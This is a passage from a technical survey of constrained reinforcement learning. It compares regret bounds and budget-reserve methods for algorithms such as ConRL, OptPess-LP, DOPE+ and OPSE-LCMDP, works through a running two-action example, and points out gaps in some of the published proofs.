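Kuang's regret measure would not reveal the problem while learning continues. Without a budget, the best policy is to take the high-cost action at both steps, so the learner has no regret until it stops, except from exploration. After that, its regret grows by 2 in each of the remaining $K/2$ episodes.

### Possible repairs

One remedy is to estimate the cost of what the learner will do next. Kalweit and colleagues estimate costs over a limited number of future steps under the learner's current policy, which lets them impose rules such as fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds. Wei and colleagues likewise stress that Triple-Q must update its reward and cost tables using the action the learner takes next, not a maximum over actions.

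This repair is enough in the two-step case. Taking the high-cost action first would have an estimated cost of $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, which fails the test, while taking the low-cost action first would have an estimated cost of 0.5, which passes. The learner would therefore take the low-cost action first and the high-cost one second, earning 1.5 per episode within its share of the budget.

The repair can also be too strict, because the algorithm still chooses the second action without accounting for the first. Suppose both actions at the first step cost 0.3 more than before. The high-cost action is still allowed at the second step, so the estimated cost at the first step is at least $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$ for either action. Neither action fits the budget, although taking the low-cost action twice would cost only 0.3.

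Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, look for a deterministic policy that is the best from every state under a probability constraint, and find that these requirements together can make learning unstable. UCB-HCQ also chooses actions deterministically and applies the same test in every state, so a repair that makes the test depend on the changing policy could cause similar instability.

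Another remedy is to subtract the cost already incurred in the episode from the threshold, which amounts to adding the remaining budget to the state. The estimate can then still assume the lowest-cost continuation. In the original two-step case, the learner would take the high-cost action first, have no budget left for a second one, and again earn 1.5. In the modified case, it would always have an action within the remaining budget.

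Neither repair prevents overspending while the cost estimates are still too low. Preventing it requires pessimistic estimates and a known safe policy to start from, as in the work of Liu and colleagues. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, reduce what has to be learned by assuming that the learner knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs. Their algorithm keeps reward regret sublinear and, with high probability, satisfies the constraints throughout learning.

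With either repair, the learner would also assess each episode separately, so in the two-policy example it would still end up taking the low-cost action every time. To alternate between the two actions, it would have to carry unused budget from earlier episodes into later ones. UCB-HCQ already records the observed total cost $\hat C$ needed for this, but uses it only to decide when to stop.

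## One budget for the whole of learning: the knapsack version

Research on knapsack constraints asks how a learner should spread one fixed budget over the whole of learning, which UCB-HCQ does not attempt. (Chen and colleagues use the same name for a budget that starts afresh in every episode.)

### Bandits with knapsacks

The simplest version has one-step episodes. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from the same $m$ actions, called arms, and sees only the chosen arm's outcome. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) adds one or more resources, each with a budget for the whole run. Each round yields a reward between 0 and 1 and uses between 0 and 1 units of each resource. The run stops in the first round when total use of any resource exceeds its budget, and that round's reward does not count. For example, a shop with limited stock can treat each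 possible price as an arm and each customer as a round, with each sale using one item.

The learner may also choose a null arm, which earns nothing and uses nothing except time. This makes more plans valid. In the two-policy example, no plan was valid with a budget below 2, because the learner had to take one of the two actions in each of the ten episodes. With a null arm, a budget of 1 allows five episodes of the action that uses less, which earn 1.5 in total.

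An alternative rule would bar the learner from any arm that might exceed the budget in the current round. Badanidiyuru and colleagues consider the two rules essentially equivalent because they differ by at most one unit of each budget. One unit is negligible in a long run, but it is a fifth of the budget in the two-policy example.

### Why the best single arm is a poor benchmark

In an ordinary bandit problem, the best policy always plays the arm with the highest expected reward, so regret compares the learner with that arm. This comparison is too lenient when there is a budget. If every cost in the two-policy example equals its mean, a budget of 5 allows the following:

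| Strategy | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap in all ten episodes | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Dear until the budget binds (six episodes) | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Dear six times, then cheap once | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Each action five times | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The costly action is now the best single arm, because the learner may stop after six episodes instead of having to play all ten. It still earns less than the best plan, which is to alternate. With a budget of $K/2$, the costly action lasts for $0.625K$ episodes and earns $0.625K$, while alternating earns $0.65K$. A learner that only matched the best single arm would therefore have linear regret of $0.025K$ against the best plan.

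The shortfall can be much larger with several resources. An example from Badanidiyuru and colleagues has $d$ arms and $d$ resources, with $B$ units of each resource. Each play of an arm earns 1 and uses one unit of that arm's own resource. Playing a single arm earns $B$ in total, while taking turns among the arms earns $dB$.

They therefore compare the learner with the best dynamic policy, which knows the distribution of every arm's outcomes and can react to how much of each resource is left. They doubt that anyone can compute this policy in polynomial time, so they use an upper bound on its reward. The bound comes from a linear program that treats every cost and reward as equal to its mean and allows fractional numbers of rounds. For the two-policy example, with $x$ dear and $y$ cheap episodes, the program is

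$$\max\; x + 0.3y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.8x + 0.2y \le 5, \quad x + y \le 10, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

The solution is $x = y = 5$, with a reward of 6.5. No dynamic policy can earn more in expectation. If each unit of the budget is valued at $7/6$ and each episode at $1/15$, the learner starts with resources worth $5 \times 7/6 + 10 \times 1/15 = 6.5$. The costlier action uses resources worth $0.8 \times 7/6 + 1/15 = 1.0$, and the cheaper one uses resources worth 0.3. In both cases this equals the action's expected reward. The null arm uses up an episode and earns nothing. The reward earned so far plus the value of the remaining resources therefore cannot rise in expectation, even if the policy adapts to past outcomes.

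### The regret rate for bandits

Badanidiyuru and colleagues give two algorithms. The first, PrimalDualBwK, learns prices like those above. It raises a resource's price as the learner uses that resource, and in each round it plays the arm that offers the most reward per unit of priced cost, according to optimistic estimates. The second, BalancedExploration, discards mixtures of arms that the data show to be suboptimal and explores each arm as much as the remaining mixtures allow. Badanidiyuru and colleagues do not say how to carry out the main step of BalancedExploration efficiently.

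Ignoring logarithmic factors, PrimalDualBwK has regret of order

$$\sqrt{m\,\mathrm{OPT}} + \mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{m/B},$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}$ is the expected reward of the best dynamic policy and $B$ is the smallest budget. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, except in the logarithmic factors. In the two-policy example with a budget of $K/2$, the formula gives about $2.4\sqrt{K}$ before constants. That is 244 out of a possible 6,500 for 10,000 episodes, but for ten episodes it is more than the whole reward.

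The bound depends on $\mathrm{OPT}$ because a bound in terms of the number of rounds can be useless when the budget is small. A shop with 500 items and a million customers, charging at most 1 per item, can earn at most 500, so a regret bound of $\sqrt{K} = 1{,}000$ would hold even if the shop earned nothing.

### From arms to policies

One could apply this theory to longer episodes by treating every policy as an arm. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, however, there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, and $\sqrt{m}$ is more than 33 million. Brantley and colleagues avoid this by learning about states and actions instead of whole policies. Before each episode, their algorithm, ConRL, takes these steps:

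1. Compute the average observed reward and cost of each action in each state, and how often each next state followed. Rewards, costs and transition probabilities do not depend on the step in their model, so the learner can pool data from all steps.
2. Add a bonus to each average reward and subtract it from each average cost. After $N$ visits, the bonus is of order $H/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithms. It is large enough to cover errors in the transition frequencies as well.
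3. Solve the linear program for the best randomised policy whose estimated expected cost is at most $(1-\varepsilon)B/K$.
4. Follow that policy for the whole episode.

With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is their algorithm for the soft-constrained setting, in which the learner may exceed the limit as long as the average excess tends to zero. (Kuang uses "soft" differently, for a problem with no limit.) They prove that, with high probability, the total reward regret and the total overspending are each at most $\mathrm{AggReg}$, a quantity of order $H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ for large $K$, ignoring logarithms.

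In the two-policy example, the linear program lets ConRL choose a policy that uses each action about half the time, which UCB-HCQ cannot do.

### Tightening the budget

To turn a bound on overspending into a hard limit, Brantley and colleagues hold back part of the budget. They set

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\mathrm{AggReg}}{B},$$

so the amount held back, $\varepsilon B$, equals the most that the learner may overspend. If the soft-constraint guarantee holds, total spending is at most

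$$(1-\varepsilon)B + \mathrm{AggReg} = B.$$

The reserve also costs some reward. To bound the loss, they use a null action, which a learner can take at the start of an episode to earn and spend nothing in it. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy with an expected cost of at most $B/K$ per episode. A policy that takes the null action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows $\pi^*$ costs at most $(1-\varepsilon)B/K$, so it satisfies the tighter limit. It loses at most $\varepsilon H$ per episode compared with $\pi^*$, since no episode earns more than $H$. The learner in turn earns at most $\mathrm{AggReg}$ less than this mixture over the whole run. Its average regret against $\pi^*$ is therefore at most

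$$\frac{\mathrm{AggReg}}{K} + \varepsilon H \;\le\; \frac{2H\,\mathrm{AggReg}}{B}.$$

The second step uses the assumption that $B \le KH$, without which the budget could never bind.

Take $K = 10{,}000$ episodes of $H = 10$ steps, with $\mathrm{AggReg} = 500$ and $B = 20{,}000$. Then $\varepsilon = 0.025$, and the limit per episode falls from 2 to 1.95. The average regret is at most 0.5 per episode, or 5,000 in total. The unsimplified bound is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3 per episode, or 3,000 in total. If the learner's estimates are better than the worst case, part of the reserve of 500 is left unused at the end.

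The argument requires a null action to exist, even if the learner never uses it. Without one, if the cheapest action costs 0.2 and the share of the budget is also 0.2, no policy can satisfy a limit below 0.2. Kuang's model has a minimum cost per step. If that minimum is positive, a learner can avoid incurring cost only by ending the whole process.

The same technique works for limits on single episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) lowers the limit by a fixed amount in every episode when the constraint is strict, and raises it when small violations are allowed.

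### How large the budget has to be

$\mathrm{AggReg}$ grows like $\sqrt{K}$, so the fraction of the budget held back is of order $\sqrt{K}/B$. If the budget grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$, the reserve eventually exceeds the budget. If it grows at exactly that rate, the learner holds back a fixed fraction however long it learns. Brantley and colleagues write that average regret vanishes if the budget is at least of order $\sqrt{K}$, but at exactly that order their bound stays constant, so the budget has to grow faster than $\sqrt{K}$ for the bound to vanish.

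Brantley and colleagues compare this with TFW-UCRL2, an algorithm Cheung published in 2019, which they say needs a budget of order $K^{2/3}$. For a million episodes, the two rates are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Cheung's setting has a single episode that never restarts, and he has to assume that the learner can always get back to every state. Brantley and colleagues acknowledge that the results are therefore not directly comparable.

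Regret that grows more slowly than $K$ can also be a weak guarantee when the budget does too. In the two-policy example with a million episodes and a budget of 10,000, the best policy uses the cheap action in one episode in twenty and earns 15,000 in total. If $\mathrm{AggReg}$ is 1,000, the simplified bound allows a total regret of 200,000, so even a learner that does nothing satisfies it. The proof supports a better bound, because taking the null action with probability $\varepsilon$ loses only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the benchmark's reward. Total regret is thus at most

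$$\mathrm{AggReg} + \frac{\mathrm{AggReg}}{B}\,\mathrm{OPT},$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}$ now stands for the total expected reward of $\pi^*$. This gives 2,500, about a sixth of the available reward. It resembles the bandit rate, with one term for the errors of learning and another for the reward lost by holding back part of the budget.

The bandit rate still applies to much smaller budgets. With a budget of 500 for a million one-step episodes, the best policy earns about 750, and the formula of Badanidiyuru and colleagues gives a regret of about 86 before constants and logarithms. A learner with such a small budget takes the null arm in most rounds, and its estimation errors matter only in the remaining rounds. $\mathrm{AggReg}$, however, counts all $K$ episodes, so it would exceed the budget of 500.

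An $\mathrm{AggReg}$ of 500 is far below the bound that Brantley and colleagues prove. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and 10,000 episodes, the leading term of their bound is about 447,000 before constants, more than the maximum possible total reward of 100,000. Even with only 5 steps and a budget of half the highest possible cost, the constants in their proof mean that it takes about 20 billion episodes for the budget to exceed $\mathrm{AggReg}$. The theorem shows how the required budget grows, but it does not give a usable $\varepsilon$ for a run of ordinary length.

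Any better soft-constraint bound, including the more recent one of Stradi and colleagues, can replace $\mathrm{AggReg}$ in the argument. However, worst-case regret is already of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ without a budget, so a better bound can only improve the factors that multiply $\sqrt{K}$.

### Expected and realised spending

The hard limit in this setting applies to the learner's realised costs, whereas $\mathrm{AggReg}$ bounds a sum of expected costs. In their appendix, Brantley and colleagues apply the $\mathrm{AggReg}$ bound to the realised costs without adding a term for the difference between the two sums. This leaves a gap in the proof, because a learner whose expected costs meet the budget may still exceed it by chance.

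The gap is easy to close. The cost of an episode lies between 0 and $H$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the realised total exceeds the expected one by no more than

$$H\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2}\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With $K = 10{,}000$, $H = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1,224, more than twice the 500 allowed for learning errors. The learner should then hold back the sum of the two, about 1,724, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.086 and raises the bound on average regret from 0.3 to about 0.91. The rate in $K$ stays the same because the extra term also grows like $\sqrt{K}$. With the much larger $\mathrm{AggReg}$ that they actually prove, this correction would be small by comparison.

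Even with the correction, the learner stays within budget only with high probability. To guarantee staying within budget, it would also have to stop whenever the next step could exceed it.

### The best dynamic policy in an episodic MDP

The benchmark $\pi^*$ satisfies the budget only in expectation, and its actions don't depend on how much of the budget is left. A dynamic policy's actions can depend on everything that has happened in this and all earlier episodes. Brantley and colleagues prove that no dynamic policy that always stays within the total budget can have a higher expected total reward than repeating $\pi^*$.

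Averaging the dynamic policy's occupancy measures over the $K$ episodes gives a single Markov policy with the same average reward and cost. The dynamic policy's total cost never exceeds $B$, so this Markov policy's expected cost is at most $B/K$ per episode, and the expected reward of $\pi^*$ is at least as high. A regret bound against $\pi^*$ therefore also holds against the best dynamic policy.

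The value of the linear program can exceed what any dynamic policy achieves. Suppose the only alternative to the null action earns 1 and costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. With 100 one-step episodes and a budget of 50, the linear program gives a reward of 100. A learner that must never exceed the budget has to stop once it has spent 50, so it earns about 96 on average. With 10,000 episodes and a budget of 5,000, the shortfall is about 40. Because the shortfall grows only like $\sqrt{K}$, measuring regret against the linear program instead of the best dynamic policy does not change the order of the regret.

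This holds because a single budget covers all of learning. *Episodic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Conversion Models* (2025) studies budgets that are renewed in every episode, where a shortfall of order $\sqrt{H}$ can recur each time. When it does, even the best possible learner has regret against the linear program that grows linearly with the number of episodes.

### The Mars rover and Box experiments

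Brantley and colleagues tested ConRL in two small grid worlds with episodes of 30 steps. In both, a random action replaced the agent's choice with probability 0.1.

In Mars rover, the agent must reach a goal without hitting rocks, and it stays where it is after doing either. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, plus $1/30$ for each later step, and hitting a rock incurs a cost of the same size. In Box, the agent must push a box to a goal while keeping it out of corners, and each step with the box in a corner incurs a cost of $1/30$.

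The experiments compared two versions of ConRL, one that used an exact method to plan in the estimated model and one that used a neural network trained on simulated episodes. Both adjusted penalties on cost instead of solving the linear program. The experiments also included ApproPO and RCPO, which adjust penalties too but were not designed to explore efficiently, and Cheung's TFW-UCRL2. TFW-UCRL2 was run by linking the end of each episode to the start of the next, and only in Mars rover, because Box had too many states for it. The results were averages over ten runs.

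Both versions of ConRL found good policies within the cost limit after far fewer episodes than the other algorithms, and incurred substantially less total cost during learning. The advantage over ApproPO and RCPO shows mainly that deliberate exploration helps. The comparison with TFW-UCRL2 is more informative about exploration methods, because that algorithm also has a regret guarantee. However, this comparison covers only one environment, in a setting for which Cheung did not design the algorithm.

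The experiments tested the soft-constraint algorithm, with a limit on the expected cost of an episode and no total budget, reserve or stopping rule. Low total cost during learning is encouraging for a learner with a fixed budget, but the experiments do not show how large a reserve it would need or how much reward it would give up by keeping that reserve.

### A later algorithm that stops before it overspends

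Lee, Overman and Lee (2023), in *Online Resource Allocation in Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, study a problem very similar to Kuang's. They write the total budget as $B = \rho KH$, so $\rho$ is the average amount available per step. Before each episode, the learner finds the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It subtracts every realised cost from the remaining budget and stops permanently once less than 1 is left, so it cannot exceed the budget in any run.

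After each episode, the learner adjusts the price $\lambda$ by the same rule as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, but with the optimistic estimate of the policy's cost and a step size of $\eta = 1/(\rho H\sqrt{K})$. In the two-policy example with $K = 1{,}000$ and $B = 500$, suppose the learner already knows both actions, all costs equal their means and $\lambda$ starts at zero. The learner uses the costlier action 62 times before the price passes $7/6$, then alternates between the two actions, and stops after episode 962 with 0.4 units of budget left. It earns 647, while the best plan earns 650. Because it overspends early, it misses the last 38 episodes, but by then it has already earned more than the best plan's average over 962 episodes.

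The regret bound depends on $1/\rho$ because of the stopping rule. If the learner stops $n$ episodes early, it loses at most $nH$ in reward, and it must have spent about $nH\rho$ more than its share up to that point. Charging $1/\rho$ for each unit of overspending therefore covers the loss, but the same factor then multiplies every error in the learner's accounting of costs. For large $K$ and ignoring logarithms, total regret is of order

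$$\frac{1}{\rho}\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}.$$

This includes the difference between expected and realised costs, which Lee and colleagues bound explicitly. They do not assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, although the learner can spend nothing by stopping.

With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps, a million episodes and $\rho = 1/2$, their full bound is about 0.34 per episode before constants and logarithms, compared with about 3.2 for Brantley and colleagues, out of a possible 5. The newer bound is smaller by a factor of order $H$, even though it allows transition probabilities to differ from step to step. For fixed $\rho$, it is also within a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$ of the lower bound for learning without a budget. The budget must still grow faster than $\sqrt{K}$, since $1/\rho = KH/B$.

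Lee and colleagues also consider a learner that sees the rewards and costs of each episode before choosing a policy, as a hotel sees a booking request before accepting it. The benchmark is then computed with the rewards and costs of all episodes known in advance. The regret bound has the same order, but it holds in expectation instead of with high probability.

Their experiment simulates a shop that orders stock for three types of customer, over 30 episodes of five steps. Averaged over 30 runs, the algorithm earned more than both a standard ordering rule that ignores customer types and a strategy that turns away the least profitable type. They say that beating the ordering rule was to be expected. They did not compare the algorithm with another learning algorithm, so the experiment shows little about how quickly it learns.

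### When rewards and costs change over time

All these guarantees assume that the distribution of rewards and costs stays the same from episode to episode. If it can change arbitrarily, a learner cannot know whether to spend now or save for later. Suppose a learner's budget covers an action in only half of $K$ one-step episodes. The action earns 0.5 each time in the first half of the run, and either 1 or 0 each time in the second half. If the learner spends a fraction $x$ of its budget in the first half, its regret against the best plan in hindsight is $xK/4$ when the reward rises to 1 and $(1-x)K/4$ when it falls to 0. One of these is at least $K/8$, so worst-case regret is linear in $K$ for every choice of $x$.

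Recent work on one-step problems avoids this by giving the learner a spending plan. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (2025) uses a plan that sets an amount for each round, and it measures regret against strategies that follow the same plan. In the example, a plan that assigns half the budget to each half of the run determines how much to save, and the benchmark must save the same amount. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) lets the benchmark deviate from the plan by a limited amount, and its learner stops in time to stay within every budget in every run.

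## A budget for every episode: learning without overspending

The algorithms for a single total budget let some episodes exceed their share, as long as savings in others make up for it. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, object that in areas such as autonomous driving even one violation can cause serious harm. They require the policy for every episode, including the first, to have an expected cost of at most the per-episode budget $b$. A learner that estimates costs from random data can promise this only with high probability:

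$$\Pr\big[\,C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) \le b \text{ for every } k \le K\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $b = B/K$, such a learner also satisfies Kuang's Definition 2 with the same probability. With a fixed starting state and randomised policies, the stricter rule does not lower the benchmark. But it slows learning, because the learner cannot try a policy until it has good evidence that the policy is valid.

### An inner and an outer estimate of the valid set

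With high probability, the valid set lies between two sets that the learner can calculate before each episode. The outer set contains the policies whose optimistic cost $\underline{C}^\pi$ is at most $b$, and the inner set contains those whose pessimistic cost $\overline{C}^\pi$ is at most $b$.

In the two-policy example with $b = 0.5$, a policy is valid if it uses the costly action with probability at most 0.5. Suppose the learner has used each action $n$ times, the average costs equal the true means, and the upper and lower estimates lie $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ above and below those means, as in the earlier 95 per cent calculation. The table shows the highest probability of the costly action in each set.

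| Uses of each action | Inner set | Valid set | Outer set | Best reward in the inner set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No policy | 0.50 | 1.00 | None |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

OptCMDP and ConRL choose policies from the outer set. After 100 uses of each action, such a learner may still play a policy that costs 0.64 per episode. A learner that chooses from the inner set stays within budget but earns less than the best valid policy, which earns 0.65. At the start the inner set is empty, because an untried action could cost as much as 1. The learner therefore needs a safe baseline policy, one known in advance to cost strictly less than the budget.

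### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu and colleagues gave the first algorithm that combines zero violation in every episode with regret of order $\sqrt{K}$. OptPess-LP knows a baseline policy $\pi^0$ and its expected cost $c^0 < b$. Before each episode, it takes these steps:

1. Calculate the average reward and cost of each action in each state at each step, and how often each next state followed.
2. Calculate an error margin $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$ for each of them, where $N$ is the number of visits and $Z = \ln(16S^2AHK/\delta)$.
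3. Add $(1 + HS)\beta$ to each average cost. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The $HS$ covers the transition probabilities, since each of the $S$ probabilities may be wrong by $\beta$, and each such error can distort the expected future cost by up to $H$ times as much.
4. Calculate the baseline's pessimistic cost. If it is at least $(b + c^0)/2$, play the baseline.
5. Otherwise, solve a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic cost of at most $b$, and play that policy.

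The learner plays only the baseline or a policy from the inner set, so all its policies are valid as long as the error margins hold.

The linear program has a solution as soon as the baseline's pessimistic cost falls to $b$, but at that point the inner set may contain little besides the baseline. The learner waits until this cost falls to halfway between $c^0$ and $b$, which ensures it can also give some weight to other policies.

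A simplified run on the two-policy example shows how this works. The low-cost action is the baseline, the error margin is again $1.36/\sqrt{n}$, and the learner assumes that an untested action costs 1. It plays the low-cost action 83 times, until its pessimistic cost estimate falls below 0.35. The learner may then use the high-cost action with probability 0.23, since this mixture would cost at most 0.5 even if the high-cost action cost 1. The mixture's true cost is only 0.34. As data on the high-cost action accumulate, the permitted probability rises towards one half.

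The first phase is far longer with the margins that Liu and colleagues actually use. For example, with 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps, 10 million episodes, a failure probability of 5 per cent and a safety gap of 1, the learner plays the baseline in about 7.5 million episodes before it tries anything else, even if the baseline passes through the same states every time.

### How mixing with the baseline limits the loss

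The regret analysis must show that the inner set contains a policy nearly as good as the best valid policy $\pi^*$. For a fixed margin $\varepsilon$, this follows from the earlier mixing argument, because a mixture of $\pi^*$ with the baseline meets the limit $b - \varepsilon$ and loses at most $\varepsilon H/\Delta$. Here $\Delta = b - c^0$ is the baseline's safety gap, which Liu and colleagues write as $\tau - c^0$.

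In OptPess-LP, the margin depends on how well the learner knows the states that a policy visits. Let $m$ be the amount by which the pessimistic cost of $\pi^*$ exceeds $b$. Once the first phase is over, the pessimistic cost of the baseline is at most $b - \Delta/2$. A mixture that follows $\pi^*$ with probability $\alpha$ is therefore in the inner set if

$$\alpha\,(b + m) + (1-\alpha)\Big(b - \frac{\Delta}{2}\Big) \le b, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \alpha \le \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + 2m}.$$

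At first $m$ is large and the mixture consists mostly of the baseline. With more data, $m$ shrinks and $\alpha$ approaches 1.

This creates a difficulty for the usual proof by optimism, which needs the inflated value of the chosen policy to be at least the true optimum. The best policy $\pi^*$ may be outside the inner set, and the mixture may earn only $\alpha V^*(b)$. Liu and colleagues make up the difference by inflating rewards further. At the largest permitted $\alpha$, the missing reward is

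$$(1-\alpha)\,V^*(b) = \alpha\,\frac{2m}{\Delta}\,V^*(b) \le \alpha m\,\frac{2H}{\Delta}.$$

Since $m$ is at most twice the sum of the cost bonuses along the path of $\pi^*$, an extra reward bonus of $4H/\Delta$ times the cost bonus is enough. Regret grows with the sum of the bonuses, so the regret bound also gains a factor of $H/\Delta$. The mixture appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to compute it.

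### Tighter margins

DOPE (Bura et al., 2022) lowers the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ by using smaller margins for errors in the transition probabilities. DOPE+ (Yu et al.) lowers it by a further factor of $\sqrt{H}$. It follows the baseline policy for a fixed number of episodes, then solves a similar program in which it also chooses the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data.

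The improvement comes from bounding the variance over a whole episode rather than at each step separately. An error in the transition probabilities matters only to the extent that the future cost differs between the possible next states. The total cost of an episode lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most of order $H^2$, and the variances of the single steps cannot add up to more than that. DOPE instead allows for a difference of up to $H$ at every step, which corresponds to a variance of up to $H^2$ per step and $H^3$ in total.

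As a result, the main coefficient of the margin changes from $2H$ to $8\sqrt{H}$, which is smaller only when episodes have more than 16 steps. With five steps, it rises from 10 to about 18. Yu and colleagues tested both algorithms in a three-state environment with 30-step episodes. Averaged over five runs of 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had less regret than DOPE, and neither exceeded the budget in any episode. They also repaired a gap in the proof for DOPE, whose margins could grow as data came in.

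The figures below show how the bound for DOPE+ depends on the safety gap with 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps per episode and 100 million episodes. They omit constants and logarithms. The highest possible reward is 5 per episode.

| Safety gap | Episodes with the baseline | Regret per episode, $\sqrt{K}$ term | Regret per episode, constant term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,250 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
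| 1 | 25,000 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 400,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 2,500,000 | 0.79 | 6.25 | 7.04 |

The $\sqrt{K}$ term scales as $1/\Delta$. The term that is constant in $K$ scales as $1/\Delta^2$ and dominates when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.1, the bound exceeds the highest possible reward even after 100 million episodes, so it gives no information.

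### Very large state spaces

All three algorithms solve linear programs that grow with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action, so the number of states can be very large. The paper states the constraint as a minimum safety score, which is equivalent to a maximum cost.

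Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, uses soft-max policies like those of Ghosh and colleagues. A weight $\lambda$ determines how strongly the policy avoids pessimistic cost. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

1. It tries the largest permitted $\lambda$. If the pessimistic cost is above $b$ even then, it plays the baseline.
2. It tries $\lambda = 0$. If the pessimistic cost is within $b$, it plays that policy.
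3. Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the interval between a $\lambda$ that fails the test and one that passes, and plays the policy for the one that passes.

If the learner knew the true values, a larger $\lambda$ would always lower the cost, which makes such a search possible. Estimated costs may not fall as $\lambda$ grows, so Kitamura and colleagues bound them above and below by the true values of slightly altered problems. The cost can be extremely sensitive to $\lambda$, by a factor of up to about $(KH)^H$, but the number of halvings needed grows only with the logarithm of this factor. For $H = 5$ steps and $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, it is about 78, ignoring constants. Kitamura and colleagues put the computation required by Ghosh and colleagues' earlier algorithm at $K^H$, which is $10^{20}$ in this example.

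The learner returns to the baseline whenever its cost estimate is too uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows only as $\log K$. The table compares the leading terms of the regret bounds, omitting logarithmic factors. All four algorithms keep every episode within budget with high probability.

| Algorithm | Assumptions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | Finite states; known baseline and its cost | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}\,/\,\Delta$ |
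| DOPE (2022) | Same | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}\,/\,\Delta$ |
| DOPE+ (2024) | Same | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}\,/\,\Delta$ |
| OPSE-LCMDP (2025) | Known features; known baseline and its gap | $H^4\sqrt{d^5K}\,/\,\Delta$ |

The last bound is useful only when a few features describe very many states. An ordinary finite problem is also linear, with $d = SA$ features, but for 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps the bound is then about 1,400 times that of DOPE+. In the experiments of Kitamura and colleagues on several linear environments, OPSE-LCMDP never exceeded the budget, while the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues sometimes did. OPSE-LCMDP handles only one constraint, because with several constraints $\lambda$ is a vector and can't be found by halving an interval. It also needs a fixed starting state.

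Kitamura and colleagues prefer to limit cost over the whole episode rather than at every step, because a drone can briefly use a lot of energy as long as it does not drain its battery. However, their guarantee is about expected energy use, so the battery can still run out on a single flight.

### Rewards chosen by an adversary

In a separate paper from the one on Slater's condition, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, let the rewards change arbitrarily from episode to episode, while the costs still come from a fixed distribution. The benchmark is the valid policy that turns out to be best over the whole run. What they can guarantee depends on what the learner knows:

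| Assumption | Algorithm | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A valid policy exists | SV-OPS | Positive-part violation grows more slowly than $K$ |
| The learner knows a strictly valid policy and its costs | S-OPS | None in any episode, with high probability |
| A strictly valid policy exists, but the learner does not know it | CV-OPS | Positive-part violation stays below a constant |

Regret grows more slowly than $K$ in all three cases.

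SV-OPS chooses policies from the outer set, which always contains the benchmark policy, so the learner can apply methods developed for unconstrained problems with changing rewards. These methods do not carry over to a learner that must be safe in every episode, because safety restricts what it can explore.

S-OPS therefore lets SV-OPS propose a policy and mixes the proposal with the known safe one. With a single budget and a proposal whose pessimistic cost $\overline{C}$ is above $b$, the mixture is certain to be valid if the learner follows the proposal with probability at most

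$$\frac{b - c^0}{\overline{C} - c^0}.$$

No episode can cost more than $H$, so this probability is at least $\Delta/(H - c^0)$, and the learner can explore from the first episode. In the two-policy example, it may use the untested high-cost action with probability $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ in that episode.

The same calculation shows that a single run can go far over budget even under a guarantee of "no violation in any episode". With five steps, a budget of 1 and a baseline that costs 0.5, the learner may follow an untested policy in one episode out of nine. If that policy incurs the highest cost at every step, those episodes cost 5 each, yet the learner has not violated its constraint, because the constraint applies to the average over the coin toss. Such a guarantee suits energy use or wear, but it does not protect a patient who happens to receive the untested treatment.

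CV-OPS first looks for a strictly valid policy. One learning method chooses policies to reduce violations, while another picks the constraint that those policies violate most. CV-OPS finds a suitable policy and estimates its costs within a number of episodes that does not depend on $K$, then runs S-OPS.

### How many episodes it takes to find a valid policy

Sometimes only the policy that comes out of learning has to be good, for example when a robot trains in a protected area. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives the number of episodes needed to find a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best valid policy. If the returned policy may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, the number is of order

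$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

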